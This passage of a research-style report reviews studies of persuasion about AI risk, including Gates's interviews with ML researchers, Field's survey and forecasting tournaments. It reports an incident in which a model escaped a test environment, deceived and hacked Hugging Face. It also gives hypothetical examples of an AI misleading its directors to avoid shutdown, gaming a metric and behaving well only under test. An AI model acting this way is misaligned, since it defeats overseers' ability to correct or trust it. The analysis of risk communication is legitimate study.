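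Trippenbach and colleagues mainly wanted to get people to act, and for that purpose people's preferences between messages may be more informative. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. But picking a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a representative. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

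Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill very many people, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the low score for existential risk does not apply to catastrophe in general. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled the average for mental health below zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although the theme came last or second last in most demographic groups. Public preferences also may not predict what moves politicians, since some British parliamentarians have signed a statement about extinction risk.

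Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They did not test whether it would, and they accept that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

The message that does best therefore changes with the outcome:

| Outcome | Message that did best | Study | Qualification |
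|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful article | Johanna | Readers found it less credible |
| Support for a federal regulator | Hopeful article | Johanna | Not significantly ahead of the others |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fearful article | Johanna | One article for each tone |
| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Fearful and hopeful articles | Johanna | Small effects |
| Most compelling reason to act | Messages about jobs | Trippenbach and colleagues | Preference only, with no control group |

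These tests cover belief, support and stated willingness to act, which are three of the five outcomes a message might affect. None shows that a message made AI a higher priority than housing or schools. It might make sense for a campaign for a pause and a campaign for a new regulator to use different articles, even if both relied on the same facts about AI.

### Whether fear of death explains the resistance

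Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly through terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon set out in 1986. According to the theory, awareness of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention but then lead them to dismiss it, because it reminds them that they will die. Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence that AI messages cause this reaction.

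Their own results don't fit the theory well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. In the focus groups on children, people repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide and whose deaths the press connected with chatbots. Even if only the thought of one's own death causes the reaction, the result for weapons of mass destruction is hard to explain, because such weapons could kill the reader too.

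The experiments with control groups are also hard to reconcile with the idea that readers defend themselves against thoughts of death. Such readers should have rejected the warning, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's fearful article both made people rate the risk higher on average. A minority may still have rated it lower, but if many of Johanna's readers had reacted defensively, more of them would probably have called the risk extremely low, and far fewer did.

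People may simply think that extinction is unlikely or that other problems are more urgent. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of people agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who did, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change was often the example. People can be unaware of their own defences, so these answers do not rule out that they were avoiding thoughts of death, but climate change seems an unlikely subject to raise for that purpose.

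Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing a message in which AI kills everyone with an equally strange and distant one in which AI takes permanent control and nobody dies. If thoughts of death cause the resistance, people should resist the first message more. The answer matters to advocates because a less threatening message might persuade someone who is defending against fear, but it won't persuade someone who has compared the risks and put climate change first.

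### A real incident in place of a warning

Warnings about superintelligence can also sound far-fetched because they describe something that has never happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July 2026 script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

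In August the firm replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a restricted test environment, acted deceptively and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says the future dangers in the script no longer seemed implausible.

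This was not a randomised experiment. The firm ran the two rounds in different weeks and changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the incident may explain only part of the improvement. The result still fits Kelman's point about vested interests, since a documented break-in doesn't depend on an executive's word.

Participants in the July groups supported six policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included tests by the Department of Energy and an emergency off switch for AI. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". An advocate seeking support for a particular law may not have to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

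### What is missing is a later measurement

No known experiment has measured the effects of AI-risk messages after a delay, although one may exist, since much of this research appears in dissertations and forum posts. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about such risks, questioned 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read a real news article or watched a real news video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory did not measure how long this effect lasted, but noted that about half of such effects tended to persist in previous research.

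There was no control group, and part of the rise may be a demand effect. The Observatory also counted viewers as affected if their estimates rose, but as unaffected if their estimates fell. People seldom give the same guess twice about something so uncertain. If a video changed nothing, but a quarter of viewers happened to guess higher the second time and another quarter guessed lower, this method would still record raised awareness in 25% of viewers. The average rise of 6.8 points does not have this flaw, so it is the better figure.

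The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second study, in which 350 Americans each saw one of seven media items in April 2023. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose most after items from *The Economist* and CNN and least after items from Fox News, which participants also trusted less. But trust may not explain the difference, because the items also had different arguments and speakers, and only 50 people saw each one.

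The Observatory's surveys also show how much opinion can change without an experiment. In December 2022, before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. By April 2023 the figure was 12.3%, perhaps because of the news coverage after the release of ChatGPT. The Observatory's later surveys found 24% and then 34% of the American public aware of the risk. A follow-up of the 2022 participants would therefore have needed a control group.

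Experiments on other subjects give a wide range for how much of a message's effect might last. In Corbett and Tangen's study of myths, about 55% of the effect of discussion remained after two months. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 14% of the AI persuaders' immediate effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

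If the rise of 0.25 points in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment faded at these rates, between 0.035 and 0.14 points would remain. Assuming that individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 830 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the larger remainder, and about 12,800 for the smaller. The June experiment had around 1,200 in each group, which is enough for the larger remainder but not the smaller. The smaller seems more likely for headlines, because reading one takes much less effort than having a conversation. A follow-up study of the same participants that found no effect would therefore not prove that the effect had gone.

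### The same kind of experiment on AI specialists

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned readings about AI risk to 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. Some read the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might escape control. Others read Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, or a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction. Participants rated statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and no reading clearly had more effect than the others.

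The experiment was too small to support Field's suggestion that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 in each group. A simple comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on a five-point scale, which is four times the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on the public. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a shift as small as the public's. The specialists may have resisted the readings, or changed their views about as much as the public did. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

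Field also proposes that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. For example, people who knew less about instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on) were more likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

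Some of the specialists' comments look more like disagreement than ignorance. One complained that the reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said it naively extended a trend from a graph. More vocabulary would not answer either complaint, but someone who knew the research and could reply to each objection in person might.

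## One-to-one arguments with 97 machine-learning researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, spoke to 97 AI researchers one at a time in February and March 2022, three years before Field's survey. Gates presented two arguments for catastrophic risk and discussed the researchers' objections. Five to six months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up email said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation with a stranger, but Gates did not ask whether people had become more or less worried, and had no control group.

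### Who took part and what they heard

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates describes emailing people without an introduction, paying them for their time and talking to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

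Invitations went to randomly selected researchers, but anyone who thought the subject silly could ignore the email. The participants were also mostly young academics. Their average age was about 31, only about a fifth worked purely in industry, and 38 were doctoral students. So the interviews are better evidence about junior researchers than about the senior engineers who decide how a company tests its models.

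Gates first asked participants what excited and worried them about AI, then described systems that could do every job humans do now, including those of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates asked whether such systems, called general AI here, would ever exist, and if so when, and then presented the two arguments. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so participants had to imagine AI systems that could carry out long projects on their own.

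Gates did not read from a fixed text, and tended to skip some questions when people seemed frustrated. Gates thought the relationship between interviewer and researcher affected how open the researcher was, as in therapy, and that it helped for the interviewer to be friendly, know the field and have some standing in it. The interviews therefore combined argument with an effort to keep people from becoming defensive. Because Gates conducted all of them, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the interviewer.

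### Two arguments that AI could escape control

The first argument is that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing harmful side effects. Designers have to turn these instructions into something a computer can measure, and the measure may leave out part of what they meant.

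Suppose a company scores its AI chief executive on profit, minus one point for each complaint that staff record. Improving the product would bring ten points of profit and one complaint, for a score of 9. Making it almost impossible to complain would bring twelve points of profit and no recorded complaints, for a score of 12. A weak system might never find the second plan, so the score would appear to work. A more capable system would be more likely to find it. A measure can therefore work well for years and then fail as systems improve.

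The second argument is that a capable system has a reason to avoid being shut off, whatever its goal, because it cannot finish a task once it is off. This is the best-known case of instrumental convergence. Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and learns to leave inconvenient information out of its one-page memos.

Suppose that finishing a project is worth 100 points, and that an honest memo leaves a 20% chance that the directors stop the project. The expected score is 80. If a misleading memo cuts that chance to 5%, the expected score is 95, and a system that picks the plan with the highest expected score will mislead the directors, even if it has no fear of death.

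Both arguments assume that future AI systems will choose plans by how well they serve a goal, and specialists disagree about this. Field, who drew up the nine statements in the 2025 survey from 42 of Gates's interviews, found that beliefs tended to cluster around two views. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that a misbehaving system could always be turned off. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

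### What the researchers objected to

Participants were divided on both arguments, and many were divided within a single conversation.

| Argument | People who answered | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will not pursue exactly what designers intend, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Capable systems will have reasons to avoid being shut off, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

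At least 18 people must have called the first argument both valid and invalid, since the counts for the two answers, 55 and 58, add up to 18 more than the number who answered. The main analysis counted these people as agreeing, which put agreement at 58%. Counting them as disagreeing lowers it to 39%. Some may have changed their minds as they talked, while others may have accepted that designers make mistakes but not that the mistakes would be dangerous. One person classified most of the answers, without a systematic second check.

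Some of the most common objections to the first argument were that:

- researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI
- humans do not always do what others want either
- companies would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them
- designers would not choose a goal that led to such behaviour
- a system does not have to match its designers' intentions perfectly to be safe

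Most of these objections are about how large the problem would be, not whether it exists. The comparison with humans is reassuring only if an AI system has no more power than a person, since colleagues, courts and voters can restrain one bad executive. Similarly, a slight mismatch between a system's aims and its designers' intentions may be harmless if people can correct it later, but it matters much more if it could be permanent.

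Testing is a stronger reply, because engineers do find many faults that way. But according to the second argument, a capable system has a reason to behave well during a test if failing would lead people to change it or switch it off. So someone who relies on testing also needs an answer to that argument.

The two most common objections to the second argument were that designers would not set the goal that way and that humans or other AI systems would supervise. In the memo example, designers could subtract points for misleading the directors. Because the misleading memo gains the system 15 points, a penalty of more than 15 would make honesty the better plan, provided the directors caught every misleading memo. If they caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 150. Supervision can work, but it works less well as systems get better at hiding things, and how fast that happens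 is an empirical question.

Seventeen researchers brought up misuse of AI by people as a bigger problem, and 11 said AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

### What remained after five months

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two replied. Gates did not send the questions to the other 11 participants, who had already agreed to let their transcripts be published. Those 11 included all five recommended participants, so everyone who received the follow-up came from the random draw.

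The results depend a little on how one treats the 15 people who gave no answer:

| Way of counting | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 82 who replied | 42 people (51%) | 12 people (15%) |
| All 97, assuming no effect on the other 15 | 42 people (43%) | 12 people (12%) |
| All 97, assuming an effect on the other 15 | 57 people (59%) | 27 people (28%) |

Even on the least favourable assumption, more than two in five reported a lasting effect. Few online experiments lose so few participants over five months, so dropout cannot explain much of the result.

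A much larger problem is that "a lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean many different things. A researcher could truthfully answer yes after becoming more worried about catastrophe, learning that AI safety was a research field, or deciding that the field's arguments were weaker than expected.

The answers may not simply measure growing concern. Of the 47 people who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the 35 others who replied. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the sceptics may have moved towards concern because they had further to go, or they may have enjoyed the discussion and become surer of their objections. The follow-up therefore can't rule out that the conversations backfired with some people.

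A control group would have shown how many people report a lasting effect after any interesting conversation. Gates could have talked to half of the researchers about something else, such as how they chose their research topics, and sent everyone the same email. Corbett and Tangen found that even an unrelated chat can be engaging. If 30% of the control group had reported a lasting effect, the arguments would account for 21 of the 51 percentage points.

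Demand effects are also likely, because the researchers were answering a friendly interviewer who had paid them. But they did not all give the answers Gates might have hoped for, since nearly half of those who replied said the interview had no lasting effect, and 85% reported no new action.

The reports of new actions are harder to dismiss as politeness, since people had to think of something they had done, but they are difficult to interpret. During the interviews, 13 people expressed interest in long-term safety research but mentioned something that held them back. Eleven of them later answered the question about actions, and none reported one. The 12 people who did report an action had all either said they would not work on the subject or never said whether they would. The new actions may have been smaller than a change of research topic, such as mentioning the subject to a colleague or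 making a different decision in an existing project.

Almost everyone interested in such research said they would need to learn more, have a specific question to work on, or have some incentive. An advocate who has an hour with a sympathetic engineer might therefore do better to spend the last twenty minutes discussing a small project that uses the engineer's existing skills than making another argument for the danger.

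### Who reported a lasting effect

The best predictor was whether people had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. The correlation between the two answers was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the 58 people whose answers to this question were recorded, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to say yes.

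An advocate can therefore learn something by asking at the end of a conversation, "Have you changed your mind about anything?" But both answers are self-reported to the same interviewer, and an agreeable person may say yes both times. Seven of the 19 people who said they had not changed their mind still reported a lasting effect later, perhaps because they thought about the conversation afterwards.

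Hardly anything else helped to predict which researchers would be affected. Age, workplace, when they expected general AI and agreement with the arguments were all poor predictors. A few specialities seemed to differ, but with dozens of comparisons in the analysis, those differences may be due to chance.

Researchers who called both arguments valid tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37) and to have more highly cited papers. This doesn't fit the idea that only people on the edge of the field take the risk seriously. But it doesn't show that successful researchers are easier to persuade, because they may have agreed before Gates called. Gates suspected that older, established people would resist more, and professional identity may well be part of the reason, but this group can hardly test that because its average age was 31.

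### Why people first have to expect general AI

Three-quarters of the participants said at some point that general AI would eventually exist. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said between 50 and 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

Nearly all the researchers who found the two arguments valid expected general AI to arrive, but many who expected it still rejected the arguments. Of those who thought it would arrive, 22% expressed interest in working on long-term safety, compared with none of those who said it never would.

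This makes sense because both arguments describe what would happen if such systems existed. A researcher can accept every step and remain unconcerned, just as someone can agree that a large asteroid would destroy a city without believing that one is on its way. An advocate who starts with misleading memos may be describing the dangers of systems that this listener doesn't expect to exist. It would be better to first find out what the listener thinks today's systems lack.

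A few people also seemed to change their minds on this point during the interviews. Of the 30 who said at some point that general AI would never exist, nine also gave a date for it in the same conversation. In the four cases that Gates checked, the "never" came first, so these cases, unlike the follow-up answers, show which way people moved. But four of the nine put the date more than 200 years away, which is unlikely to change what anyone does at work.

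### What researchers like to read

Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, later looked for writing and talks that would appeal to the same kind of audience. In their pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, about 28 authors of machine-learning papers rated eight pieces for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them.

The favourite was a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. Gates's talk about the interviews came second, followed by an article in which Sam Bowman urged fellow language researchers to engage with safety. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why AI systems built with current methods could be hard to control came second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Participants often said they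 wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Everyone received the pieces in the same order, which could have affected the ratings. For example, Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's posts and may have been rated lower by comparison. But the order alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the correlation between a piece's place in the order and its popularity was close to zero (0.02).

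The ratings also don't show which piece changed anyone's mind. The most popular posts contain little about existential risk, while the two least popular pieces argue for it directly. Researchers may have preferred the pieces that required them to accept the least. Participants also knew who had written each piece, so some of the preference for technical writing may have been a preference for respected colleagues. Gates and Burns could have separated these explanations by showing the same essay under different names and asking for an estimate of the risk before and after reading it.

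One of the eight pieces, Stuart Russell's essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, was also among the four texts that Field assigned at random. Field's readers found it the most plausible of the four, but it did not detectably change their opinions.

### Does learning about safety make people concerned?

Many of Field's participants knew little about safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41% of the rest.

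If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, as Field suggests, teaching researchers the basic concepts should make them more concerned. But the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism may instead come largely from the safety specialists in the sample.

About 9% of the participants who gave their occupation worked on AI safety, and Field recruited most of them through a safety fellowship. They almost certainly knew the concepts, and their average answers imply that none of them agreed that humans could always turn AI off. Removing them from the group familiar with scalable oversight raises the share of that group who agreed from 15% to about 25%, and shrinks the gap with the unfamiliar group from 26 percentage points to about 16. That leaves fewer than twenty people in the familiar group.

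The same few safety researchers could also explain most of the weak correlation (−0.23) that Field found between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, including them would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

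Gates explained the argument to every interviewee, including those who had never heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Just over half of these newcomers called the first argument valid at some point, compared with about six in ten of those who already knew the term. Researchers evidently don't need to know the literature to find the argument convincing. But nearly half of the newcomers were not convinced after hearing it explained, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole reason for scepticism.

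Newcomers were also more likely to report a new action at work, as one would expect if learning about the risk has some effect. But the correlation was only 0.24, and it was one of many in the analysis. The evidence is consistent with a modest effect of learning, though much of the link that Field found probably reflects who chooses to learn about safety.

People can also share a general concern about catastrophic risks and still disagree about how serious they are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. An advocate who hears an engineer express concern should still ask whether the engineer thinks the risks are overstated.

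### How opinion moved without the interviews

The views of machine-learning researchers were changing anyway. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used almost the same questions as the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% (2016) | 69% (2022) |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
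| Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Share who see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction | 48% (2022) | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording (2023) |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a rise in support for safety research that works out to about 3.3 percentage points a year. If the rise was steady, support would have grown by only about 1.5 points between Gates's interviews and the follow-up. Expected dates for human-level AI later shifted much faster. AI Impacts found that they moved one to five decades earlier in the fourteen months between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. During those months ChatGPT appeared and prominent scientists began to warn the public, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of the warnings. If Gates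 had sent the follow-up in late 2023, many participants would probably have moved their dates earlier even without the interviews.

The 2022 survey could have served as a rough substitute for a control group. AI Impacts sent it that summer, at almost the same time as the follow-up email, to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, almost the same population as Gates's. If Gates had asked one of the survey's questions, such as the chance of an extremely bad outcome, he could have compared the two groups. The comparison would have been imperfect, since only 17% of those invited to the survey responded, but it would have given some idea of the direction of change.

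The direction in which the dates moved is more trustworthy than the exact dates. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, yet respondents' answers to the two questions in 2023 were 69 years apart, about five times the 13-year shift in answers to the first question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the headline years also depend on how analysts choose to fit a curve to each person's few estimates and then combine the curves. AI Impacts also drew its participants from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

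Differences in who chose to respond could bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. A constant bias would not affect the trend, but publicity about AI risk in 2023 may have changed who was willing to answer.

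Researchers' belief in a catastrophe did not clearly rise as they came to expect general AI sooner. In 2023, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. The average was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the median with the far higher estimates of an audience at Harvard. Researchers may rarely be concerned unless they expect general AI, but these surveys suggest that expecting it sooner doesn't by itself make them think a catastrophe is much more likely.

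*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities who work on using AI to automate AI research. Even these specialists disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether AI systems that build better AI systems would set off explosive progress. Unfamiliarity with the idea is unlikely to explain their disagreement, since they work on the first step towards it.

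## Long debates among forecasters and a lecture at Harvard

About half of the machine-learning researchers who answered Vael Gates's follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but some of them had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. Specialists and senior officials today often already know the case and have decided what they think of it, so more argument may do little to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, twice had people who disagreed about AI risk argue for weeks or months, and their estimates stayed far apart. At a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026, estimates rose mostly among people who knew less about the subject.

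### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants estimated the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and explained their reasoning to one another. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The other 80 were experts, 32 of them in AI.

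According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and cash prizes for teams would push both towards good answers. The prizes did not depend on agreement, so participants had little to gain by pretending that an opponent had persuaded them.

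Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for their accuracy. Organisers can instead use reciprocal scoring, which pays people more the closer they come to predicting the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters. A participant who thinks the risk is 5% but expects the other group to settle on 1% can expect to earn the most by predicting 1%, whatever the true risk is. This gives her a good reason to understand what other people think, but not to agree with them.

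*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other.

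The tournament may not have tested the arguments at their best. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who saw comments and messages dwindle over the months, and another who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believed.

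By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

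This does not show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no detectable relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. The experts expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, but were closer to the truth only about AI.

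### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They also recruited eleven concerned people, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

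The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, about as long as a hundred of Gates's interviews, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google's AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views.

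Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Average of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
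| Average of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics showed no clear shift in either direction. Their median rose slightly while their average fell, and five raised their estimates while four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

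Even when concerned participants changed their estimates, the sceptics' arguments had little to do with it. Six lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because governments were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians and the public were paying far more attention to the subject. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Of the other three, one cited how often other species had died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. A control group of concerned people who spent those two months at their usual work might have lowered their estimates by about as much.

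These answers also show a problem with using such estimates to measure persuasion. Someone who believes that warnings are working should lower her estimate of the danger, so it can fall from 25% to 20% even if she takes the risk as seriously as before. Researchers can separate this effect from a loss of concern by also asking how likely a catastrophe would be if governments did nothing.

### What the two sides disagreed about

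At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to list the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants and the sceptics each summarised the other side's case largely as that side did. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone would be hard. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, but it is unlikely that they disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments.

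Both sides also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Gates's interviews suggested that researchers seldom accept the case for concern unless they expect general AI. The sceptics in these debates expected something close to it, but most still thought a catastrophe by 2100 was very unlikely.

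They differed over what would happen next. Compared with the sceptics, the concerned participants thought that AI systems would develop dangerous goals more often, that an advanced system could more easily kill everyone, and that society would respond less adequately. They also expected AI to move far beyond human ability much sooner. The median answer for when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

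The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, such as the death of half of humanity or a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Much of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe would happen and whether anyone would survive, but an official who hears a sceptic say 0.12% may think the sceptic is unworried about AI.

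Several sceptics also thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance. An advocate who wants such a person's support for outside safety tests can ask for it without first spending 80 hours debating the probability of extinction.

### Evidence that could move them

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, should change people's estimates the most. They and the participants thought of about 250 questions and collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

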